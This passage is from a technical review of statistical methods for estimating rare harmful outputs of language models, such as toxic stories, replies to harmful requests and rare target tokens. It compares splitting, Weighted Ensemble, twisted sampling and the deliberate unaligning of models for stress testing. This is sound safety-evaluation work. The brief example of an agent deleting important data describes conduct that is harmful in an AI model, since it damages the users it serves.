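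The estimates differed from these references by 2.6% on average over 20 runs. With one of the scores that had done well on handwritten digits, they were off by 56.6%. But the references are uncertain, with intervals that extend an average of 27.9% on either side. Wang and colleagues say that the 2.6% shows agreement within that uncertainty, not recovery of a true value. If those are 95% intervals, even a perfect estimate from separate data would typically miss the references by about 11%. The much smaller difference of 2.6% suggests that the estimates and the references share much of their data.

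The trial tests whether the score can keep harmless replies, which are the large majority, out of the failure region. If one user in 1,000 is hostile, a tenth of the replies to them are failures and a quarter of those failures score above the threshold, then high-scoring failures make up one reply in 40,000. The count would double if just one harmless reply in 40,000 also scored above the threshold. The best score kept enough harmless replies below it even when as few as one user in 1,000 was hostile.

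It also tests the score on a second style of attack. The score also worked there, but the old correction gave an error of about 42%. After Wang and colleagues refitted the correction on labelled replies from the new attack, the error fell to 2.93%. A tester would therefore need a fresh set of labelled failures for each new kind of hostile behaviour.

The trial doesn't show that subset simulation needs fewer samples than plain testing. Wang and colleagues say plain testing needs one to ten million samples, but that figure applies to sampling from all users. A tester who accepts their assumptions can sample only hostile conversations and multiply the result by the assumed share of hostile conversations. This takes 300 to 1,900 independent tests for a 10% error. The trial also doesn't show whether subset simulation can find failures that are rare even among hostile users, because nobody has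 a reference value for those.

### The chance of one particular next token

Reference values exist for a much simpler kind of failure. Wu and Hilton, whose statement of the problem AISI adopted, draw each token of a prompt independently from a known distribution and measure how often the model's top-scoring next token is a particular target token. The target tokens are not harmful, but the models are small enough to run on 4.3 billion random prompts, which gives reference values for probabilities down to about one in a billion. At that level, the reference value is based on about four occurrences and has an error of 48%, compared with less than 5% at one in ten million.

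Wu and Hilton proposed two kinds of estimator. The first, importance sampling over prompts, has two versions, ITGIS and MHIS. Both search for token sequences that make the target likely, then reweight them by their true probability. For the rarest targets, they often find no such sequence and return zero.

The second kind extrapolates from the model's activations. Just before picking a token, each of these models condenses the prompt into a list of 512 numbers. The method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits this list into a part that points in the target's direction and a remainder. It then combines the first part from every prompt with the remainder from every other, so 65,536 real prompts yield 4.3 billion artificial combinations. This assumes the two parts are independent, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated. In practice, the method tends to overestimate probabilities,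 most of all for the rarest tokens.

#### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, applies adaptive multilevel splitting to the same 512 numbers, which, unlike words, can change by small amounts. They first record the activations from 65,536 random prompts and rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal spread. They then assume that each coordinate independently follows a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution.

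The severity score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so it reaches zero when the target ties for the highest score. The run starts with 2,000 real activations. At each level it keeps the top 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves every copy 900 times. Each proposed move combines a random step with a drift towards more typical activations, and must pass both a density test and the level test.

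At a level probability of 0.4, a target with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about 13 levels and 23 million moves, and one with a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 levels and 41 million moves. Each move has to repeat only the final step of the model's run. On the two-layer model, an estimate for one token took 408 seconds, compared with 72 and 132 seconds for the two importance-sampling methods and 1.3 seconds for extrapolation.

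The trial covered 256 target tokens. At 408 seconds per token, splitting would take 29 hours to cover them all for a single prompt distribution, whereas the plain Monte Carlo runs measured every token in the vocabulary at once. Splitting makes sense here for a tester who cares about a few particular outputs.

#### Which error costs more

Parulekar and Liu tested models with one, two and four layers on eight prompt distributions, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To compare the methods they needed a penalty that stays finite when an estimate is zero and that lets the tester say whether underestimates are worse than overestimates. For a true value q and an estimate e, it is

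q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to e.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero, and α sets the balance between penalties for overestimates and underestimates. If we ignore ε, then at α = 1.5 the penalty for an estimate that is wrong by a factor of m in either direction is 2(√m + 1/√m − 2), or 59 for a thousandfold error. At α = 2, the penalty is 5.9 for a thousandfold overestimate and 992 for a thousandfold underestimate.

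| Layers | Penalty | Splitting | Extrapolation | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal (α = 1.5) | 17 | 67 | 225 | 456 |
| 2 | Equal | 51 | 54 | 443 | 453 |
| 4 | Equal | 28 | 47 | 707 | 380 |
| 1 | Heavier on underestimates (α = 2) | 670 | 7.9 | 83,800 | 312,000 |
| 2 | Heavier on underestimates | 20,500 | 2,020 | 338,000 | 285,000 |
| 4 | Heavier on underestimates | 4,550 | 857 | 538,000 | 279,000 |

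When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, splitting does better than extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and almost equally well on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more heavily, extrapolation does better on all three, by a factor of 85 on the one-layer model. Both methods do better than importance sampling in every case, largely because of importance sampling's estimates of zero.

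None of these methods is precise. An average penalty of 17 would result if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 100. A few very bad estimates probably account for much of that average, and the estimates for most tokens are closer.

The second penalty is often more relevant to safety decisions, because mistaking a one-in-a-million failure for a one-in-a-billion failure is more dangerous than the reverse. This favours extrapolation, which tends to overestimate but does not always do so. At α = 2, the penalty for overestimating these probabilities cannot exceed about 20, because an estimate cannot exceed 1. Yet on one prompt distribution, labelled "hex", extrapolation's average penalty on the two-layer model was 14,600, which only severe underestimates can produce.

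Noise in the reference values also affects the ranking. When Parulekar and Liu left out targets that had turned up fewer than 20 times, or fewer than 50, in the 4.3 billion plain runs, splitting no longer consistently beat extrapolation under equal penalties. Splitting still did better on all three models for targets seen between 50 and 200 times, a probability of roughly one to five in 100 million.

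#### Good chains, wrong distribution

The worst estimates from splitting were more than a thousand times too low, and the usual checks did not reveal the error. Acceptance rates were close to their 57% target in both good and bad runs. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined, scores became effectively unrelated after 9 to 13 moves, and every copy made 900 moves. Repeated runs also agreed with each other. Estimates from five runs on the same token typically varied by a factor of 1.3 or less, while errors varied from one token to the next by factors ranging from 5 to more than 1,000.

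The likely cause is the assumed distribution of activations. The method estimates how often the target wins when activations follow the fitted curves, but activations from real prompts may behave differently far out in the tails. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 hard targets from the "hex" distribution. When they used normal curves instead of Student t curves, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low. The share was 8% for Student t curves with five degrees of freedom and zero for those with three, which have heavier tails. It was also zero when they let the coordinates take extreme values together.

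A tester with no reference values could not have known which curve to choose. Parulekar and Liu chose theirs using more common targets, with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, which plain testing can estimate. This is sensible, but it relies on the same curve fitting targets that are a thousand or more times rarer.

Moving through activations can also make the estimate include failures that could never happen, because some of the lists of 512 numbers that the chains reach may not correspond to any prompt. Parulekar and Liu therefore call their estimates diagnostic evidence and recommend checking them against real inputs. They also note that nobody has tried the method on larger models, or on whole replies instead of single tokens.

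### Inputs with a known structure

Random token strings have a known distribution but little meaning, and the distribution of real messages is unknown. Some inputs, such as school maths problems, can be meaningful and have a known distribution, because a tester can vary the numbers according to a stated rule and still have a sensible question with a checkable answer.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) work with problems of this kind in *Measuring nines of reliability*, a paper on maths benchmarks that models now answer almost perfectly. Their method, Five-Nines, is named after 99.999% reliability, or a failure probability of 0.00001, and uses importance sampling over structured inputs. Eshra and colleagues list it with Wu and Hilton's work among the methods that estimate the probability of rare outcomes under a distribution over inputs.

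Importance sampling here means drawing more of the variants that the model is likely to get wrong. It needs no Markov chain or graded score, since answers can be marked just right or wrong. The tester can also run all the evaluations in parallel. But the tester needs a good idea of which variants are hard, because the sample will contain few failures on variants that look easy.

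## Trials on language models: how often a fixed prompt gives a rare output

A language model that samples its tokens may answer the same prompt harmlessly 100,000 times and then write something toxic. The methods in this section hold the prompt fixed, whereas those above search for rare prompts. Here the failure probability p is the chance that one reply to that prompt is a failure, and each complete reply counts as one evaluation.

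With a fixed prompt, the model defines the distribution of replies, so the tester doesn't have to build one. The tester also doesn't need Markov chain Monte Carlo, because they can stop a reply after 20 tokens, copy it, and let the model finish each copy separately. Each continuation is a correct random draw given the opening, as in a driving simulation restarted partway through. It is still difficult to judge which unfinished replies are likely to end in failure.

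### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues adapt a method that Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim devised in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. Weighted Ensemble sampling starts N replies to the same prompt and gives each a weight of 1/N. It then repeats three steps at a series of checkpoints:

1. The model extends every reply by some number of tokens, with weights unchanged.
2. The program sorts the replies into groups using a signal of progress towards failure, such as the severity score of the text so far.
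3. Each group gets a new number of places, usually the same for all groups. The program fills them by drawing replies from the group with probability proportional to weight, and shares the group's total weight equally among the copies.

A small group of promising replies therefore grows into many copies, each with a small weight, and a large group of ordinary replies shrinks to a few, each with a large weight. The estimate of p is the final total weight of the replies that failed.

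Suppose a tester starts eight stories and sorts them at two checkpoints into calm and dark ones, with four places for each group.

| Stage | Calm stories | Dark stories |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint, before copying | 6 with weight 0.125 (total 0.75) | 2 with weight 0.125 (total 0.25) |
| After copying | 4 with weight 0.1875 | 4 with weight 0.0625 |
| Second checkpoint, after one dark story turns calm | 4 with weight 0.1875 and 1 with weight 0.0625 (total 0.8125) | 3 with weight 0.0625 (total 0.1875) |
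| After copying | 4 with weight 0.2031 | 4 with weight 0.0469 |

If two of the last four dark stories turn out toxic and none of the calm ones do, the estimate is 2 × 0.0469, or 0.094. Plain Monte Carlo testing with eight stories can only give estimates that are multiples of 0.125.

Unlike subset simulation, this method keeps some low-scoring replies at every checkpoint. A reply that looks ordinary at first can therefore still count towards the estimate if it turns toxic late, but its large weight then makes the estimate jump.

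#### Why the estimate is unbiased

Every unfinished reply has some chance of ending in failure. The sum of these chances, each multiplied by its reply's weight, stays at p on average throughout the run. At the start, every reply is empty and has chance p, so the sum is p. Extending a reply may raise or lower its chance, but the average change is zero. Copying also leaves the expected sum unchanged, because the program draws replies in proportion to their weights and preserves each group's total weight. When all the replies are complete, each chance is 0 or 1 and the sum is the estimate, so the estimate averages p.

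The argument works for any number of replies and any progress signal, as long as the program uses only information available at that checkpoint and gives every occupied group at least one place. The tester can switch signals partway through a run. A poor signal makes the estimates vary more but does not bias them.

#### The condition for beating plain testing

For large N, the variance of the estimate is about σ²/N, where

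σ² = U₀ + the sum, over all later checkpoints and groups, of (π²/α) × (U + V).

Here π is the true probability that a reply falls in the group, and α is the share of places the group gets. U measures how much a reply's chance of failure will typically change before the next checkpoint, and U₀ is its value for the initial empty reply. V measures how much the chance of failure differs between replies in the same group, so it is small when those replies are similar. Giving more places to a group with uncertain outcomes reduces that group's contribution.

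The variance of plain Monte Carlo is p(1 − p)/N. Liu and colleagues therefore show that Weighted Ensemble needs fewer replies only if

σ² < p(1 − p),

and that the speed-up at equal error is p(1 − p)/σ².

If the signal is pure noise and each group's share of places matches its probability, the U terms add up to p(1 − p), and the V terms increase this total. The method then does worse than plain testing because copying at random only replaces some independent replies with duplicates.

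An example shows how good the signal has to be. Suppose that 1% of half-finished stories have turned dark, that one dark story in 1,000 ends in failure, and that stories that have not turned dark never fail. Then p is 0.00001. The tester uses one checkpoint and divides the places equally between two groups. The signal always puts 1% of stories in the promising group.

| Share of dark stories that the signal puts in the promising group | Speed-up over plain testing |
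|---|---|
| 100% | 48 |
| 90% | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 1% (no better than chance) | 0.5 |

Missing a tenth of the dark stories removes most of the saving, and missing half removes all of it. This is because the missed stories are in the ordinary group, which holds 99% of all stories but gets only half the places. If there were ten groups, nine of them for promising stories, the ordinary group would get only a tenth of the places, and missing a tenth of the dark stories would remove the whole saving.

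The formula assumes that the tester fixes the grouping rule before the run. In most of their trials, Liu and colleagues form the early groups by clustering the replies from the current run, so they treat the formula as an approximation in those trials. The unbiasedness result still holds.

### Toxic stories from a small model

The main trial used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, and a separate classifier that scored toxicity. The prompt describes a girl who finds a huge old cabinet and tries to open it, and it ends with "when suddenly". Each run produced 14,336 stories.

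The toxicity score of an unfinished story reflects the text so far, which may not be unusual early on. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried using the model's hidden states, which can carry information about what comes next. They grouped stories with similar hidden states up to the eighth checkpoint, then switched to the toxicity score.

The table shows their results from a reported 40 runs, with calculated figures for plain Monte Carlo testing. The speed-ups are calculated from the spread of the estimates.

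| Progress signal | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation of one run, per million | Runs that returned zero | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain testing, calculated) | 12.4 | 29.4 | 84% | 1 |
| Random groups | 21.4 | 70.0 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score only | 18.6 | 47.9 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then score | 11.9 | 29.3 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Layer 3 and final layer, latest token, then score | 12.5 | 20.7 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
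| Layer 4, average of all tokens, then score | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Even with the best signal, subset simulation would need about 3.7 million stories for a 10% error, only about half the 8 million that plain testing would need. The classic formula for subset simulation gives a speed-up of about 140 times at a similar probability, but it assumes a score that guides the samples well from the start.

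The factor of two is uncertain because a few high estimates can dominate the measured spread, and because these versions were selected from a larger set that Liu and colleagues tried. The percentages of runs that gave an estimate of zero also fit a total of 34 runs better than the stated 40.

Liu and colleagues put more emphasis on how close the averages came to the reference value of 12.4 per million. The two best versions were within about 4% of it, while the score-only version was 50% above it. The reference comes from 1,048,576 plain replies, which works out at only 13 toxic stories, so it has an error of about 28%. The average has an error of about 25% for the best version and about 40% for the score-only version. The differences mean little, because the reference and these two averages agree within their errors.

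#### Many hits, little information

In the score-only runs, 97% of the finished stories were toxic, yet the method needed more than twice as many replies as plain testing to reach the same error. A high share of failures therefore doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Many of the toxic stories begin with copies of the same few early openings, so the estimate depends on how much weight those openings happened to get.

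Another common diagnostic, the effective sample size, is misleading for the same reason. It counts the failures after allowing for their unequal weights. The best version had an effective sample size of 752, which would imply an error of 3.6% if the stories were independent, but the actual error of one run was about 160%. A tester with only one run could have reported an error range more than 40 times too narrow.

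### Harmful requests to larger models

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests with an automatic grader. They averaged the final layer's hidden states over all tokens, a signal that had worked fairly reliably in the story trials. Each run used 1,024 replies, and the reference value came from 10,000 replies drawn by plain Monte Carlo.

The next table shows the spread across five runs divided by the reference value, assuming the published spreads are standard deviations, as they are in the story trial.

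| Type of request | Reference p | Plain testing (calculated) | Score only | Hidden states, then score | Speed-up of the hidden-state version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.026 | 19% | 16% | 20% | 0.9 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.038 | 16% | 31% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 62% | 60% | 27% | 5 |

For the two more common failures, plain testing would have been at least as accurate as the hidden-state version with the same number of replies. The fivefold saving for illegal goods is more encouraging, but a standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so the true saving could be much smaller. All three probabilities are far above the range where plain testing becomes impractical.

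#### When the definition of failure changes

Weighted Ensemble, like plain testing, lets the tester revise the estimate without generating new replies if a reviewer later decides that milder replies also count as harmful. The tester adds up the weights again, and the estimate remains unbiased.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with a story about a rhinoceros. They ran each method for a toxicity threshold of 5, where p was 44 per million, then reused the same stories to estimate p at a threshold of 3, where it was 289 per million. The Weighted Ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%. Two other methods, which had learned to produce the most toxic stories, underestimated p at the lower threshold by about 60% because they had rarely generated milder stories.

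### Changing how the model writes

Those two competing methods use importance sampling. They change the generation process so that failures become common, then reweight the results to match the original model.

The weight of a whole reply is the product of one ratio per token, so small changes compound. If the altered process makes each token of a 100-token reply 5% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 130 times as likely. As with a single sampling centre, a failure that the altered process rarely produces can have a very large weight.

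#### Learning which openings lead to failure

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a "twist function" to score unfinished replies. Ideally, the score would be proportional to the chance that the reply will end in failure. If one opening has a 0.1% chance of failure and another has a 0.001% chance, the twisted sampler should make the first 100 times more likely, relative to the second, than the original model does. With a perfect twist function, every sampled reply would end in failure and the sampler would give the exact value of p.

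Training the function requires examples of failures, which are scarce when p is small. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that learning becomes difficult when the original model is unlikely to produce the desired outputs. They repeatedly retrain the model towards those outputs, so that each round has more examples to learn from. They aim to generate text that meets given constraints, not to estimate probabilities.

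Earlier in 2026, Liu and three of his co-authors on the Weighted Ensemble paper had addressed the same shortage in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*. Their method adds intermediate events, the central idea of subset simulation, to the twisted sampler. A twist function trained on the top tenth of ordinary replies by severity score can make such replies common. These replies provide examples for a stricter level, and the process repeats until failures appear. The method still needs a score that ranks replies sensibly at the intermediate levels, and training at each level adds computation.

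Their main comparisons with Weighted Ensemble use the original twisted method, so they don't show how much the extra levels help. On the cabinet story, the original method's standard deviation for a single run was 43 per million. Calculated as in the table above, this is a speed-up of about 0.5, so plain testing would have needed about half as many replies. On the requests for illegal goods, all five runs returned zero, although 1,024 plain replies would contain two or three failures on average.

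#### Sampling from an unsafe version

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead create unsafe versions of the model, sample from those and correct the estimate with importance weights. They report that this method matches plain Monte Carlo with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that it can estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples.

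A speed-up of ten to twenty would make 500 samples roughly equivalent to 5,000 to 10,000 plain samples. At p = 0.0001, that many plain samples would contain between half a failure and one failure on average, giving a relative error of 100 to 140%. If the 500 samples gave a much smaller error than that, the speed-up at this probability was well above 20. A 10% error, for instance, would mean a speed-up of 2,000.

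The method did less well when Liu and colleagues ran it on the cabinet story. Its estimates had a spread of 37 per million, which corresponds to a speed-up of about 0.6. But they were testing a competitor's method on a new task, where p was about a tenth as large, and better settings might have improved the result.

#### Retraining the model to fail

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) question whether testers will usually have a good progress signal. If the failure is an AI agent deleting important data, most unfinished runs may give no sign of it. The ideal signal would be the probability that a run will eventually fail, but calculating it exactly requires considering every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10^47 possible ten-token replies. Training a model to predict the probability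 would again require examples of failures.

This objection also applies to Weighted Ensemble, although Liu and colleagues point out that their signal only has to separate replies with different chances, not predict the chance accurately.

Yang and colleagues avoid the need for examples by changing the model's weights. They define a smooth signal that rises as failure becomes more likely, and use its gradient to train a version of the model that fails often. A penalty keeps each token choice close to the original model's. The program adjusts this penalty according to the effective sample size, so that a few replies don't dominate the estimate.

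The trials covered more than 300 events with independently estimated reference probabilities, using GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For events where a particular token appears in the reply, with probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9, the method reportedly reduced computation, including training, by an average factor of more than 800.

The estimates were still coarse. On GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than 10^−7, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Each estimate needed only 128 samples after training. For an event with probability 10^−8, plain testing needs about 300 million replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An 800-fold reduction in computation would still leave the equivalent of several hundred thousand replies, so nearly all the computation goes into training rather than the 128 samples.

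### Editing whole replies

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts Markov chain Monte Carlo to text. At each step, the method cuts a finished reply at some point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result.

The method replaces the strict thresholds of subset simulation with a gradual preference. In the biased distribution, a reply with score φ has a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(−λφ). Negative values of λ favour high scores, and more negative values favour them more strongly. The program runs chains at several values of λ and combines all the samples by reweighting them to the original model. This reweighting requires a normalising constant for each value of λ, which the program estimates by solving a set of equations that link the constants.

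One trial applied the method to an 8-million-parameter TinyStories model to estimate how often it writes text that is unusually hard to read. This task is easier than finding a sudden harmful act because readability is a graded score that changes with small edits.

Yang and colleagues ran the same method on their own events and found no failures when the verified probability was below about 0.00001. They attribute this to the method's local moves, which rarely reach a failure far from the replies already in the chain. They are a competing group, but their explanation is consistent with subset simulation's weakness on isolated failures.

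### Extrapolating from less safe models

The post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes a way to estimate a model's failure rate without sampling rare failures. The tester blends the safe model with a less safe one, measures the failure rate of blends that fail often, and extrapolates the trend to the safe model. In the post's experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate followed a nearly straight line at rates below 50%. The method reportedly reduces the number of rollouts thirtyfold.

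Suppose a blend that is 80% unsafe fails 10% of the time and one that is 60% unsafe fails 1% of the time. If the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line, each further 20-point drop in the unsafe share divides the rate by ten, so the safe model fails with probability 0.00001. The tester needs only 2,000 replies, 1,000 from each blend.

Extrapolation also magnifies random error. The lower rate would rest on about ten failures, and its error counts four times in the final estimate. One standard deviation on that estimate is a factor of about 3.6 in either direction. More replies would reduce this error but wouldn't test whether the line stays straight. If the rate fell only fivefold per step below 1%, both measurements would be the same, but the true probability would be 0.00008, eight times the estimate.

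According to the post, the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere. The method's advantage is that it needs only a pass or fail verdict, so it can handle long conversations or an entire automated attack on the model.

### What each method needs

Weighted Ensemble works with the original model and needs no training. The tester must be able to pause replies and continue them from any point. Using hidden states also requires access to the model's internals. With a commercial service that returns only text, the severity score has to guide the whole run. In the cabinet trial, the version guided by the severity score did worse than plain Monte Carlo testing.

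The published savings don't count the same costs:

| Method | What the tester needs | Speed-up over plain testing | What the comparison counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble | Resumable replies and a good progress signal | 0.2 to 2.2 at p ≈ 0.000012 | Replies |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Token probabilities and a trained twist function | 0.5 on the same story (calculated) | Replies |
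| Angell and colleagues | Token probabilities and an unsafe version of the model | 10 to 20 in their tests, 0.6 on the same story (calculated) | Samples |
| Yang and colleagues | Weights, gradients and a smooth training signal | Over 800 on average for p from 10^−9 to 10^−7 | Computation, including training |
| Extrapolation | A less safe model to blend and a trend that holds | 30 (claimed) | Replies |

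Liu and colleagues gave Weighted Ensemble and the two other methods the same number of replies, and report that Weighted Ensemble also finished sooner because it needed no training. In the table, only the figure from Yang and colleagues compares total computation with plain testing. It applies to failures at least a hundred times rarer than those in the cabinet trial, and any working method can save far more computation when failures are that rare.

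#### One prompt at a time

A fixed-prompt estimate also applies to only one prompt, whereas the failure rate across all users is an average over their prompts. Plain testing can estimate that average directly by generating one reply to each of many randomly chosen prompts, but Weighted Ensemble needs a separate run for each prompt. At 14,336 replies per run, 1,000 prompts would take more than 14 million replies and might still not include the few that cause most of the failures.

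Dorman and colleagues suggest combining accurate estimates for a small set of prompts with a method that Erik Jones and others published in 2025. That method uses the riskiest prompts in a sample to predict how much worse the worst prompts will be in a much larger set. This combination adds a second extrapolation, from the tested prompts to the ones users will send, and more replies per prompt would not reduce the error from that extrapolation.
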